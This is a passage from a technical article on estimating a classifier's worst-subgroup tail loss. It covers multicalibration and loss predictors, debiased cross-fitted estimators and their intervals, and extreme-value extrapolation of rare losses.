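Both approaches try to improve on the self-entropy estimate. *When does a predictor know its own loss?* (Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues, 2025) shows what must be true of a classifier for that to be possible. The paper covers two-class problems with proper losses, for which the true probabilities give the lowest expected loss. Cross-entropy and squared error are both proper, but the theorem also requires losses between 0 and 1, so using cross-entropy requires some limits on the predicted probabilities. The paper defines a loss predictor's advantage as how much lower its mean squared error is than that of the self-entropy estimate.

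The argument starts from an identity. Let p be the probability that the classifier gives to label 1, let y be the true label (0 or 1), and let H(p) be the self-entropy estimate. Then

ℓ(y, p) = H(p) + (y − p) s(p), where s(p) = ℓ(1, p) − ℓ(0, p).

The self-entropy estimate can therefore be wrong on average only where the labels differ on average from the predicted probabilities. In the example with confidence 0.999 and accuracy 90%, the average of y − p is −0.099 and s(p) is −6.9. Their product, 0.68, is the gap between the estimate of 0.008 and the true risk of 0.69.

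Now suppose that a loss predictor has advantage a, and let δ be its estimate minus H(p). Expanding the squares gives

a = 2E[δ(ℓ − H(p))] − E[δ²] ≤ 2E[δ(ℓ − H(p))].

Replacing ℓ − H(p) with (y − p) s(p) turns this into

E[δ s(p) (y − p)] ≥ a/2.

The product δ s(p) weights the inputs. Under these weights, the labels differ systematically from the predicted probabilities, so the classifier is miscalibrated on inputs that the loss predictor has identified. Multicalibration rules this out because it requires calibration within each of a collection of subgroups, not just overall. A loss predictor can therefore beat the self-entropy estimate only if the classifier fails multicalibration on some subgroup that the predictor's attributes can define.

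A weaker converse also holds. If the weighted average for some δ between −1 and 1 is β, adding βδ to the self-entropy estimate gives a loss predictor with an advantage of at least β². An evaluator who finds a miscalibrated subgroup can therefore use it to predict losses better, and the developer can use it to improve the classifier. If a network has a second output that predicts the network's loss, and that output has a large advantage at the end of training, then the main output could still be better.

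The link between miscalibration and predictable losses does not hold where s(p) is zero, because both labels then give the same loss. For cross-entropy and squared error, this happens at p = 0.5, so a classifier that always predicts 0.5 may be badly miscalibrated even though its self-entropy estimate is exactly right. This exception matters little for tail losses under cross-entropy, because s(p) is largest for very confident predictions.

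Gollakota and colleagues tested the link on two data sets, one on credit card defaults and the other on a bank's marketing campaign. They trained six kinds of classifier and four kinds of loss predictor, which estimated the classifier's squared error from the input features and the classifier's prediction. They measured multicalibration error as the largest calibration error in any subgroup, using 13 subgroups in one data set and 15 in the other, defined by features such as occupation, education and gender.

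Loss predictors had a larger advantage over the classifiers with worse multicalibration. For decision trees, support vector machines and naive Bayes, the advantage was also larger within the worse-calibrated subgroups. Logistic regression, random forests and neural networks were well calibrated overall, and the loss predictors had almost no advantage over them, even within subgroups. The experiments support the theory for a bounded loss and a short list of named groups, but they do not show how well the method finds a small unnamed group with extreme losses.

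### What a failed search means

A bad subgroup may exist even if a loss predictor cannot beat the self-entropy estimate, because the theorem covers only subgroups that the chosen kind of loss predictor can define from the attributes it receives. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) notes that the available data and computing resources determine which subgroups multicalibration can cover.

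Small groups are hard to find even when the right attributes are available. Suppose a classifier is perfectly calibrated except on 1% of inputs, where it has confidence 0.99 but is right only half the time. With squared error, the self-entropy estimate for this group is 0.01 and the true risk is 0.49. Because the group is small, a perfect loss predictor would have an overall advantage of only 0.0023, and the theorem guarantees just 0.00002. A test set of 1,000 examples would contain about ten from this group, too few to learn much from.

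Rabanser and Papernot draw a stronger conclusion in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025), which studies classifiers that decline to answer when unsure. They argue that if no loss predictor beats the self-entropy estimate, the classifier's ranking of inputs by risk is close to ideal. Their proof assumes that the loss predictors can express whatever pattern separates the actual ranking from the ideal one, which may not be true of the small network they trained on a ResNet's internal features.

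In their tests, the loss predictor's advantage grew substantially during training on CIFAR-100 and on a set of car photographs, but hardly changed on CIFAR-10. These results measure change since the first epoch, so the advantage on CIFAR-10 was not necessarily near zero. Temperature scaling improved calibration but barely changed which inputs ranked as risky. Averaging the probabilities of five separately trained networks improved the ranking most, so such an ensemble is a sensible candidate for the second model.

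New features can reveal failures that are undetectable from the original inputs. Gollakota and colleagues give the example of an X-ray screening network trained on data from many hospitals. A hospital that uses it may have doctors' observations and medical histories that the network never received. Even if the network is multicalibrated for complex subgroups defined by the X-ray, it may be miscalibrated for a simple subgroup defined by medical history. Features from a large pretrained model can also help. An evaluator whose first search fails may therefore gain more from adding new information than from fitting a more complex regression to the original inputs.

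### Choosing an approach

Probabilities from a second model are the better choice when that model is clearly stronger than the classifier or makes different mistakes. This is common when the deployed classifier must be small, fast or easy to interpret. The evaluator can also apply the second model to unlabelled inputs, which helps when a rare group has many images but few labels. One set of probabilities is enough to estimate any loss at any classifier temperature, whereas a loss regression needs a new fit for each loss and temperature.

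Loss regression is better when no good second model exists or when there are plenty of labelled examples for the attributes that matter. It learns directly from the classifier's observed failures and does not depend on another model's very small probabilities. It can also work well on tables of measurements. Vasilyev and colleagues predicted the squared errors of a neural network on data about the energy efficiency of buildings, where the network's mean squared error was 7.54. In predicting these squared errors, a random forest had an average absolute error of 2.21, against 6.74 for linear regression. These are again averages over all examples.

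An evaluator can also combine the two methods by using the expected loss under the second model as an attribute in the loss regression. The regression then has less to learn if the second model is informative. It can also correct the second model's errors in a particular group, provided there are enough true labels from that group and the other attributes identify it.

The most serious problem arises when the second model fails on the same inputs as the classifier, perhaps because both learned from the same data. Their agreement would then look like evidence that the risk is low. Suppose that, on the 20 images in group B that the classifier gets wrong, the second model assigns probability 0.99 to the classifier's wrong label. The estimated risk for each of those images is then 0.08, although the actual loss is 8.

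Regression can have part of the same weakness if it uses features from either model. For example, all 20 mistakes in group B might be on cloudy images, while the features do not distinguish cloudy images from clear ones. The regression could still estimate the group's mean loss, because it uses true labels, but neither method would detect the higher risk of the cloudy images. Detecting it would require true labels for those images and a record of which images were cloudy.

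## Turning fitted risk into a tail average, with a correction and an interval

Whether fitted risks come from a loss regression or from a second model's label probabilities, the evaluator has to turn them into an estimate of W_α. Putting them directly into the cutoff formula gives the plug-in estimate, which carries over any error in the fit. Li and colleagues therefore add a correction based on held-out losses and compute an interval around the corrected estimate.

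### The procedure

The evaluator starts with labelled examples that the classifier did not train on and splits them at random into K equal parts, called folds. Five is a common choice. For each fold in turn, the evaluator does the following:

1. Fit μ̂ on the other folds and find the cutoff q̂, the (1 − α) quantile of the fitted risks there.
2. On the fold itself, compute the plug-in estimate, which is the lowest value over η of η + mean[(μ̂(Z) − η)₊] / α.
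3. Set τ̂(Z) to 1/α for examples in the fold with a fitted risk of at least q̂ and to 0 for the rest. Add the mean of τ̂(Z)(ℓ − μ̂(Z)) over the fold to the plug-in estimate.

The average of the K results is the corrected estimate, which statisticians call "debiased". Rotating the folds is called cross-fitting, and it lets every example contribute to the result without using any example's loss to both fit and correct the same model. Finding q̂ requires only attributes, so unlabelled examples can make it more precise.

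Without this separation, the correction can fail completely. Suppose a tree gives each image in the 1,000-image example its own leaf. On the images used to fit the tree, every fitted risk equals the recorded loss, so ℓ − μ̂(Z) is always zero and the correction adds nothing. The estimate at α = 4% stays at 5.5, the tail average of the raw losses, although W_α is 4.025.

### Where the added term comes from

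The correction estimates how much the tail average would change if the true conditional risk replaced the fitted one. Suppose each fitted risk changes by a small amount δ(Z). This raises or lowers the values above the cutoff, and it may also move the best cutoff. The move has almost no effect, because the cutoff formula is flat in η at its minimum. (Danskin's theorem is the general version of this fact.) The tail average therefore changes by about the mean of δ(Z) over the selected examples:

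change in tail average ≈ E[τ̂(Z) δ(Z)].

The change of interest is δ = μ − μ̂, so

W_α ≈ plug-in estimate + E[τ̂(Z)(μ(Z) − μ̂(Z))].

The true risk μ(Z) is unknown, but it is the expected loss for examples with attributes Z. Since τ̂ depends only on Z and the other folds, the evaluator can replace μ(Z) with the recorded loss ℓ without changing the expected value. This gives the term in step 3.

The correction removes the part of the estimated tail average's error that is proportional to the error in μ̂. If the conditional risks vary smoothly around the cutoff, the rest is roughly proportional to the square of the error in μ̂, so halving the error in μ̂ cuts the rest to about a quarter.

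### What the correction repairs

In the 1,000-image example, the fit that keeps 60% of each group's distance from the mean gives group B a fitted risk of 2.56 and group A one of 0.26. At α = 4%, any cutoff between these values selects exactly group B, and τ̂ is 25 for its images. If the held-out images have the same proportions as the original 1,000, the correction is

0.04 × 25 × (4.025 − 2.555) = 1.47,

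which raises the estimate from 2.56 to the true value of 4.025.

The correction leaves the estimate at 1.73 for the tree that puts group B in a leaf with 60 images from group A. The fitted risk and the mean held-out loss in that leaf are both 1.73, so the residuals ℓ − μ̂(Z) average zero.

The reason for the difference is simple when the selected examples make up exactly an α share of the fold. The plug-in estimate is then their mean fitted risk, and the correction is the mean of ℓ − μ̂(Z) over the same examples. The fitted risks cancel:

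corrected estimate = mean held-out loss of the selected examples.

Once the evaluator adds the correction, the fitted risks only determine which examples the evaluator selects, so shrinkage that leaves the ranking intact does no harm. But W_α is the highest mean risk of any subgroup with an α share, so the expected loss of the selected examples cannot exceed it. If the regression ranks some low-risk examples above high-risk ones, the corrected estimate is too low on average, even if the plug-in estimate was too high.

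The table compares the two estimates for several fits in a large data set with the same proportions. The corrected estimates use exactly an α share of the examples, with ties at the cutoff broken at random.

| Fit | Plug-in, α = 4% | Corrected, α = 4% | Plug-in, α = 10% | Corrected, α = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True conditional risk | 4.03 | 4.03 | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| Shrunk to 60% | 2.56 | 4.03 | 1.18 | 1.73 |
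| Mixed leaf (40 from B, 60 from A) | 1.73 | 1.73 | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| Random leaves of five | 4.08 | 3.91 | 2.14 | 1.68 |
| One image per leaf | 5.50 | 2.11 | 3.06 | 0.99 |

With one image per leaf, the fit ranks new images almost at random within each group. At α = 4%, half the selected images come from group A, whose mean loss is 0.1975, so the corrected estimate is about half the true value. The plug-in estimate for the same fit is 37% too high. A large gap between the two estimates, in either direction, is therefore a sign of a poor fit. A small gap is weaker evidence of a good fit, because the mixed leaf has no gap.

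Shrinkage can change the ranking when it affects small groups more than large ones. Suppose group B has only 10 images, a new group C has 100 images with a mean loss of 2, and group A makes up the rest. A single tree with the penalty λ = 27 from the earlier example gives fitted risks of 1.39 for group B and 1.66 for group C, so at α = 1% the method selects ten images from group C. The plug-in estimate is 1.66 and the corrected estimate is 2, although W_α is still 4.025.

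### Ties at the cutoff

The rule in step 3 can select too many examples when many have the same fitted risk. With the shrunken fit at α = 10%, the cutoff q̂ is the fitted risk of group A. Every image has a fitted risk at least that high, so the rule selects all 1,000 images instead of 100. Their residuals average zero, so the correction is zero and the estimate stays at 1.18 instead of rising to 1.73. The same happens at α = 4% if the software sets q̂ to the lowest value in its possible range.

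Ties can also make the correction too large. Suppose shrinkage also lowers the mixed leaf's fitted risk, to 1.45. At α = 4%, the rule selects all 100 images in the leaf, 2.5 times as many as it should, and gives each a weight of 25. The correction is 2.5 × 0.28 = 0.70, so the estimate is 2.15, above the leaf's mean loss of 1.73.

Li and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that conditional risks are spread continuously around the cutoff. Region, year and most other categories violate this assumption, and so do the fitted values of a small tree. An evaluator can break the ties by adding a tiny random number to each fitted risk. *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria, 2021) uses this method and proves that noise between 0 and ε changes the target by at most ε. In the paper's experiments, ε was 0.00001.

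### A lower bound that survives a bad fit

Ranking errors push the corrected estimate down, so as the data grow it settles at or below W_α, even if the regression never converges to the true conditional risk. *Treatment Effect Risk* (Kallus, 2022) proves the corresponding result for the average effect of a policy on the people it affects worst. There the tail is at the low end, so a bad ranking makes the estimated effect look better than it is.

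An evaluator can therefore trust the corrected estimate more when it is high than when it is low. If the lower end of its interval is above the acceptable loss, some subgroup with an α share very probably has an unacceptable mean loss, even if the regression is crude. If the whole interval is below the acceptable loss, the classifier may be safe, or the regression may have missed the worst subgroup.

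Kallus illustrates this with an experiment on job counselling in France. He considers replacing private agencies' counselling with a public programme. On average, this raised the share of people who found work within six months by an estimated 1.22 percentage points. Using only a linear regression to rank people, he finds with 90% confidence that the change has a negative average effect on a subgroup of about 56% of them. When he ranks people by only four attributes (age, leaving high school early, African origin and living in the Paris region), he detects no significant harm. Both analyses use the same people and outcomes, so the second result reflects the less informative attributes and is not evidence that the change is harmless.

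### Several tail shares at once

Evaluators often plot W_α for many values of α. The true curve never rises as α grows, but the corrected estimates can, because each has its own sampling error. Kallus recommends sorting the estimates into decreasing order as α grows, which can only improve them. He also shows how to compute an interval for the difference between the tail average and the overall mean. The same examples enter both averages, so much of the sampling error cancels in the difference when α is close to 1.

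The certificate α* is the smallest tail share at which the mean loss is acceptable. Li and colleagues estimate it from the plug-in curve, without the correction. With the shrunken fit and a mean-loss limit of 1, the plug-in curve gives an α* of about 12%. The corrected curve gives the true value, 19%, so an evaluator who has already computed that curve should read α* from it.

### The interval

To form an interval, Li and colleagues estimate the variance as

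σ̂² = Var[(μ̂(Z) − q̂)₊] / α² + Var[τ̂(Z)(ℓ − μ̂(Z))].

The correction is computed within each fold and averaged over the folds. The 95% interval is the corrected estimate plus or minus 1.96 σ̂/√n, where n is the total number of examples. The variance σ̂² has two parts: the first reflects chance differences in how many high-risk examples the sample contains, and the second reflects the spread of losses among the selected examples. When the tail fraction α is small, the second part usually dominates, and the interval is about as wide as one for the mean of αn losses.

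For the shrunken fit at α = 4%, with a cutoff of 1, the formula gives a standard error of 0.71. That is slightly too small. The formula adds the two variances as if the two parts were uncorrelated, which is true only when the fitted risks are correct. Here both parts are high for group B. A safer method is to compute one number for each example,

q̂ + (μ̂(Z) − q̂)₊ / α + τ̂(Z)(ℓ − μ̂(Z)),

and take the variance of these numbers. The standard error is then 0.78, and the 95% interval runs from about 2.5 to 5.6. It is wide because the estimate rests on 40 images, half of which have a loss of 8.

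The interval accounts for sampling error but not ranking error. For the mixed leaf, it runs from about 0.2 to 3.3 and misses the true value of 4.025. With ten times as many images and the same mix in the leaf, it narrows to between 1.2 and 2.2, so the extra data makes the evaluator more confident in a wrong estimate.

### What the theorems promise

Li and colleagues prove that the corrected estimate is approximately normal around W_α in large samples, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so four times as much data halves the width of the interval. The loss needs no upper limit, but its variance given Z must stay below some fixed bound for all values of Z. The conditional risks must also be spread continuously around the cutoff, and the largest error in μ̂ over all values of Z must shrink faster than n^(−1/3). The estimate of the cutoff must be about as accurate.

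For treatment effects, *Assessing External Validity Over Worst-case Subpopulations* shows that no well-behaved estimator has a smaller variance in large samples than the one it proposes. The estimator for losses has the same form, so a cleverer formula would probably add little precision.

The condition on μ̂ is weaker than it would be without the correction, since the plug-in estimate reaches the 1/√n rate only if the errors in μ̂ average out or shrink that fast. It may still be stricter than necessary. Kallus needs only a rate of n^(−1/4) for his version of the estimator, though he assumes bounded outcomes. That rate comes from the remaining error, which is roughly the square of the largest error in μ̂. If the largest error shrinks faster than n^(−1/4), its square shrinks faster than 1/√n and becomes negligible beside the sampling error.

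Even the weaker condition is hard to meet with many attributes. One way to guarantee it is to assume that the conditional risk is a smooth function of Z. Kallus cites a result under which the function must have more than d/2 derivatives, where d is the number of continuous attributes. With ten such attributes, it needs more than five derivatives, and by the standard formula a rate of n^(−1/3) would require more than ten. Nobody can check this smoothness from data, and a classifier's loss may well change abruptly between kinds of input.

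Li and colleagues also prove bounds for finite samples. One of them is meant for neural networks and other very flexible fits. For losses between 0 and B, it limits the error in each fold to

(2/α) × [√(excess squared error) + misspecification + C B (2K ln(2/δ) / n)^(1/4)]

with probability at least 1 − 3δ. The excess squared error measures how much worse μ̂ predicts held-out losses than the best function the method could have produced. Misspecification is the distance between that best function and the true conditional risk, and C is an unspecified constant. The number of attributes does not appear, so Z can be an image or a text.

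This bound shows what the error depends on, but it isn't useful for computing an interval because the factor 2/α makes it very loose for small tails. With 0-1 loss, α = 5%, 10,000 examples, five folds and 95% confidence, the last term alone is about 10.5 even if C is only 1. The loss can never exceed 1. Getting that term below 0.1 would take more than a trillion examples. In the mixed-leaf example at α = 4%, the misspecification term is about 30, while the actual error is 2.3. The bound also grows in proportion to the error in μ̂ rather than its square, so it shows no benefit from the correction.

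Another theorem allows losses with no upper limit but requires them to be sub-Gaussian, which means that very large losses are about as rare as under a normal distribution. It also requires the true conditional risk to be a function that the regression method can produce. Cross-entropy losses with an exponential tail are not sub-Gaussian, because an exponential tail falls more slowly than a normal one. An evaluator who uses cross-entropy without clipping can therefore rely on the large-sample result but not on this finite-sample one.

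### Where the conditions fail

The condition on the *largest* error in μ̂ is the hardest to satisfy in a rare group. A regression can have a small average error and still be far off for 1% of the data. With 1,000 examples, such a group has only ten, and penalties and minimum leaf sizes pull its fitted risk toward that of its neighbours. The theorem describes how the estimate behaves as those ten examples become thousands, but doesn't establish how good it is with ten.

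Some of these failures disappear with more data. If the minimum leaf size stays at 100 while the sample grows from 1,000 to 10,000 images, group B grows from 40 images to 400 and can have its own leaf. But a regression without interactions between attributes will miss a group that is high-risk only for a particular combination of age and race, however large the sample, if neither attribute has an effect alone.

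The theorems also do not establish whether XGBoost, the program that Li and colleagues use, meets the condition. *Robust inference for risk heterogeneity under group imbalance* (2026), which develops another debiased estimator, does not prove that XGBoost satisfies the paper's convergence assumption and relies instead on simulations with misspecified models. The variance of its estimator also rises as the minority subgroup gets smaller, so estimates for rare groups are noisy as well as possibly biased.

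Subbaswamy and colleagues describe the same danger for worst-case losses. A penalized regression may smooth over rare regions with high loss, and the estimate for a small tail may be too low unless the data set is very large. The correction does not remove this danger when smoothing mixes a rare region with its surroundings, because the region's examples can no longer rank highest by fitted loss.

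### Evidence from simulations and surveys

Li and colleagues test their estimate against a known answer only in a simulation, where 5% of the examples follow the opposite labelling rule. The classifier is linear and takes five normally distributed inputs. The loss is the hinge loss, which is zero when a prediction is correct by a large enough margin and grows linearly as the score moves in the wrong direction. To find the true worst-subgroup loss, they drew 150,000 values of the attribute and averaged the loss over 100,000 simulated examples for each. They ran the estimate 40 times at each sample size.

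The estimates approached the true value as the samples grew, but the experiment is weak evidence about the correction. It uses a single split into two halves instead of rotating folds, and it writes the estimate in the plug-in version's notation, so it may not have included the correction. The losses are also easier than cross-entropy losses, since a hinge loss with normal inputs is sub-Gaussian. With a tail of 30%, even the smallest sample of 1,000 examples leaves about 150 tail examples in the half used for the final step.

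Some evidence suggests that the corrected estimate is stable on real data. *Assessing External Validity Over Worst-case Subpopulations* applies it to a survey experiment with 20,783 Americans. Some were asked whether the country spends too much on "welfare", and others whether it spends too much on "assistance to the poor". Estimates of how the wording affected particular kinds of people differed by a factor of up to 25 between linear models, random forests and boosted trees. The corrected tail averages were similar across the three methods and across sample sizes from 5,000 to 20,000.

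This agreement does not prove accuracy, because all three methods can miss the same group. The smallest tail in that comparison was 20%, and according to the paper, instability is likely when α is very small. Evaluators most need the corrected estimate for rare groups with extreme losses, but neither study tests it on such a group with a known true risk.

### The dispute over a second estimator

Subbaswamy and colleagues developed their estimator at about the same time as the first version of Li and colleagues' method. Their problem is more general. An evaluator can hold the distribution of some variables fixed and let only others change. For example, they ask how a model that diagnoses sepsis would perform if doctors ordered tests differently for the same mix of patients. The cutoff then depends on the fixed variables. When nothing is fixed, the cutoff is a single number and the target is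 W_α. (They write 1 − α for the tail share.)

They estimate both μ̂ and the cutoff η̂ on the other folds, and then average

η̂ + (μ̂(Z) − η̂)₊ / α + τ̂(Z)(ℓ − μ̂(Z))

over the fold. The only difference from Li and colleagues' estimate is that the latter searches for the best η again within the fold, while this version keeps η̂.

Subbaswamy and colleagues evaluated the sepsis model on 10,000 patients from one hospital, where doctors ordered a certain lab test for 11% of patients. In the estimated worst 39% of cases, doctors ordered the test 23% of the time, the same rate as at a second hospital. The model's accuracy at the second hospital was close to the estimated worst-case accuracy and well within the 95% interval. This is encouraging, but it is only one comparison, and the tail covers more than a third of the patients.

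Li and colleagues argue that this estimator is not debiased. They say it needs a correction for errors in η̂ as well as in μ̂, because it treats the cutoff as a separate estimated quantity. They also object that the proof cites Danskin's theorem, which concerns the result of an optimisation, although the formula contains none.

The charge can be tested by checking whether small errors in μ̂ or η̂ have a first-order effect on the expected estimate. The formula becomes simpler if the terms with μ̂ are combined. For a selected example they add up to (ℓ − η̂)/α, and for any other example they are zero. Since losses average to μ(Z), the expected estimate is

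M(μ̂, η̂) = η̂ + E[1{μ̂(Z) ≥ η̂} (μ(Z) − η̂)] / α,

where 1{…} is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise.

Start with the cutoff. Raising η̂ slightly increases the first term at a rate of 1. It lowers the second at a rate equal to the share of selected examples divided by α. At the true values that share is exactly α, so the two effects cancel. Raising the cutoff also drops a few examples from the selection, but these have μ(Z) almost equal to η̂, so they contribute almost nothing. The derivative is

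∂M/∂η = 1 − P(μ(Z) ≥ η) / α = 1 − α/α = 0.

A small error in μ̂ changes the estimate only by moving examples across the cutoff. Again, those examples have μ(Z) − η̂ close to zero, so the first-order effect is zero. The estimator is therefore debiased with respect to both μ̂ and η̂, provided that the conditional risks are spread continuously around the cutoff.

For example, suppose conditional risks are spread evenly between 0 and 1. At α = 10%, the true cutoff is then 0.9 and W_α is 0.95.

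| | Error of 0.01 | Error of 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected estimate if only the cutoff is too high | 0.9505 | 0.9520 |
| Expected estimate if only the fitted risks are too high | 0.9495 | 0.9480 |
| Plug-in estimate if the fitted risks are too high | 0.9600 | 0.9700 |

Doubling the error in either quantity quadruples the error in the expected estimate, from 0.0005 to 0.002, as it should if there is no first-order effect. The error of the plug-in estimate doubles.

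Kallus proves a general result for an estimator of the same form, in which the cutoff is estimated separately. The bias is at most proportional to the squared errors in the fitted effects and in the cutoff, apart from a term that arises only with treatments. His proof is an answer to the criticism, though he does not discuss the dispute.

The criticism of the original proof is partly right. Subbaswamy and colleagues cite Danskin's theorem where ordinary differentiation is enough. They also differentiate as if the selection changed gradually, although each example is either in or out. Neither flaw changes the conclusion, because the terms involved are zero at the true values. The cutoff needs no extra correction because the formula is flat at the true cutoff, which is also why Li and colleagues can ignore the cutoff's movement in their own derivation.

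The two estimates can still differ in a finite sample. With the same fit, folds and selection, Subbaswamy and colleagues' version is never lower, because keeping η̂ cannot give a smaller value than searching for the best η. The difference is about

f (η̂ − q)² / (2α),

where q is the best cutoff within the fold and f is the density of the fitted risks there. If both cutoffs come from samples of similar size, this difference shrinks in proportion to 1/n, much faster than the 1/√n width of the interval. In the 1,000-image example at α = 4%, both versions give 4.025 for the shrunken fit with any cutoff between the two groups' fitted risks, and both give 1.73 for the mixed leaf.

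## Estimating losses rarer than the data can show

The corrected estimate compares fitted risks with held-out losses, so it needs enough examples in the tail. With 1,000 images and α = 0.1%, the tail holds one image. An evaluator who cares about failures that rare can collect more data, extend the tail with a fitted curve, or deliberately search for failures.

### Failures that the sample misses

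If a kind of failure affects a fraction p of examples, the chance that n independent examples include no such failure is (1 − p)^n. With n = 1/p, this is about e^(−1), or 37%. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 3/p examples.

Suppose that 0.1% of images have a loss of 16, another 2% have a loss of 8, and the rest have smaller losses. The true tail average of raw losses at α = 0.1% is 16. In a sample of 1,000 images, the estimate is the largest loss, which is 16 in 63% of samples and 8 in nearly all the others. The estimate averages 13.1 and is never too high.

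Fixing the cutoff in advance does not solve the problem. *Rare event simulation for electronic circuit design* (2021) derives the bias of an estimate that equals the mean of the losses above a known cutoff, or zero if there are none. On average, this estimate is too low by the true value times the chance that no sampled loss exceeds the cutoff. In this example, that is 37% of 16, or 5.9.

### Why small tails give low estimates

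The empirical tail average underestimates the true value on average, even when the tail is not empty. For any cutoff η chosen in advance, the cutoff formula applied to a sample gives the right value on average. But the empirical estimate uses the η that gives the lowest value on that same sample, so it is never higher than the sample's value at the true best cutoff. *Stochastic approximation of CVaR-based variational inequalities* (2020) notes that the estimate still converges to the true value as the sample grows.

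*Quantifying and Correcting the Bias in Estimated Risk Measures* (Kim and Hardy, 2007) measured this bias for insurers, who often have only a few hundred slow simulations. The table shows the paper's results for α = 5%, as percentages of the true tail average. The standard deviation measures how much the estimate varies from sample to sample.

| Simulated loss | Bias, 200 values | Standard deviation, 200 values | Bias, 1,000 values | Standard deviation, 1,000 values |
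|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put option, lognormal prices | −2.7% | 16.9% | −0.5% | 7.4% |
| Put option, prices that switch between calm and volatile periods | −2.1% | 12.7% | −0.4% | 5.6% |
| Pareto distribution (a power law) | −1.3% | 18.0% | −0.3% | 8.1% |

The bias is small next to the random error, including for an exponential tail, the typical shape for cross-entropy losses. With a rate of 1 and k examples in a small tail, the bias is about −1/(2k) and the standard deviation is about √(2/k). For five tail examples, these are −0.1 and 0.6.

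Kim and Hardy also tried to remove the bias with the bootstrap. They resampled from the data, computed how far the tail average fell on average, and added that amount to the original estimate. This removed nearly all the bias at α = 5% but made the estimates more variable. For the Pareto losses with 200 values, the total error rose from 18.0% to 18.4%. *A Note on Nonparametric Estimation of the CTE* (2009), which uses an actuarial name for the tail average, proves that no estimator is unbiased for every continuous distribution. An evaluator with few tail examples therefore gains more from a wider interval or more data than from a bias correction.

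### Extending the tail with a fitted curve

Extreme value theory offers a way to estimate losses beyond the data. It uses the moderately large losses, which are more common, to learn how quickly the tail falls off. Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin (2026), in *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory*, review the approach. For most common distributions, the amounts by which losses exceed a high threshold u approximately follow one family of curves, the generalised Pareto distribution:

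P(ℓ − u > y | ℓ > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ).

The scale σ sets the typical size of the excesses, and the shape ξ (xi) sets how heavy the tail is. At ξ = 0 the curve is the exponential e^(−y/σ). A positive ξ gives a power law, and a negative ξ puts an upper limit on the losses. If ξ is 1 or more, the mean and the tail average are both infinite.

The method, known as peaks-over-threshold, has three steps. The evaluator chooses u, estimates σ and ξ from the excesses by maximum likelihood, and then computes the far quantile and the tail average. If a share ζ of all losses exceeds u, the (1 − α) quantile for a smaller share α is

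q = u + (σ/ξ) × [(ζ/α)^ξ − 1].

Above q, the excesses follow the same kind of curve with the same ξ and a scale of σ + ξ(q − u). The mean of a generalised Pareto distribution is its scale divided by 1 − ξ, so

tail average = q + [σ + ξ(q − u)] / (1 − ξ) = (q + σ − ξu) / (1 − ξ).

Suppose that 2% of losses exceed u = 5 and that σ = 1.2. For the worst 0.1% of losses, ζ/α = 0.02/0.001 = 20. If ξ = 0.1, then q = 9.19 and the tail average is (9.19 + 1.2 − 0.5) / 0.9, or about 11.0. If ξ = 0.3, then q = 10.83 and the tail average is about 15.0. The table gives the tail averages for other shapes and shares.

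| Shape ξ | Worst 2% | Worst 0.1% | Worst 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 6.1 | 8.9 | 10.6 |
| 0 | 6.2 | 9.8 | 12.6 |
| 0.1 | 6.3 | 11.0 | 15.6 |
| 0.3 | 6.7 | 15.0 | 29.0 |

The four curves nearly agree on the worst 2%, where there are data, but differ by a factor of almost three at 0.01%. The estimate at 0.01% therefore depends mostly on ξ, which is hard to estimate. *Bias-Corrected Peaks-Over-Threshold Estimation of the CVaR* (Troop, Godin and Yu, 2021) uses the standard result that the standard error of ξ is (1 + ξ)/√k for k excesses. With 1,000 images and 20 excesses, the standard error is about 0.25 when ξ is 0.1, which is too large to tell 0.1 from 0.3. With 10,000 images and 200 excesses, it is 0.08.

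The curve also adds only modest precision. With 10,000 images and ξ = 0.1, the estimate of 11.0 has a standard error of about 0.8 under Troop and colleagues' formula, compared with about 0.85 for the average of the ten largest losses. At ξ = 0.3, the standard errors are 2.1 and 2.5. The curve helps more when the tail is even heavier or contains only one or two examples, or when a lower threshold provides more excesses. If the same curve fits the top 10% of losses, using those 1,000 excesses reduces the standard error at ξ = 0.1 to about 0.7.

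### Choosing the threshold

A low threshold uses more data but may bias the estimate by including losses too small to follow the curve, while a high one leaves few excesses and makes the fit noisy. If the curve fits above u, raising the threshold to v should leave ξ unchanged and increase σ by ξ(v − u). An estimate of ξ that keeps drifting as the threshold rises is therefore a sign that u is too low.

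Troop and colleagues instead chose the threshold with a series of goodness-of-fit tests and then corrected for the remaining bias. They tested this on 15 heavy-tailed distributions, with α = 0.2% and samples of 5,000 to 50,000 values. The average threshold was between the 80th and 96th percentiles, depending on the distribution. Their corrected estimate had the lowest error except in a few cases with 5,000 values, where only ten values fall in the tail. For most distributions, the 95% intervals contained the true value nearly 95% of the time. For the worst distribution, they contained it only 73% of the time, even with 50,000 values, because that distribution approaches the Pareto shape very slowly.

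These results cover only tails with ξ strictly between 0 and 1. They exclude cross-entropy losses with an exponential tail, which have ξ = 0. Troop and colleagues leave light tails for later work.

### What the curve cannot know

Engelke and colleagues stress that a region without data contains no information, so any guarantee there must rest on an assumption. The assumption here is that the rarest losses continue the pattern of the moderately rare ones. It is wrong if a different kind of failure occurs too rarely to appear in the data, such as a camera fault that affects one image in 50,000.

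It can also fail for simpler reasons. In the original 1,000-image example, every loss above 5 is exactly 8, and no smooth curve describes that. If predicted probabilities are floored at 10^(−7), losses can't exceed about 16.1, so the table's estimate of 29.0 would be impossible. Wrong labels can also produce very large losses, and a few of these can raise ξ considerably.

If the calculation above is applied to fitted risks instead of raw losses, to estimate W_α at a very small α, the regression's errors affect the extrapolated tail. If the fit shrinks each risk's distance from the mean to 60% of its true value, the excesses over the corresponding threshold shrink by the same factor. The shape ξ is unchanged but σ is 40% too low, so the extrapolated tail average is also only 60% of its true distance from the mean. A goodness-of-fit test would not detect this error, and the correction from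 held-out losses cannot fix it where there are no held-out examples.

### Letting the tail depend on the attributes

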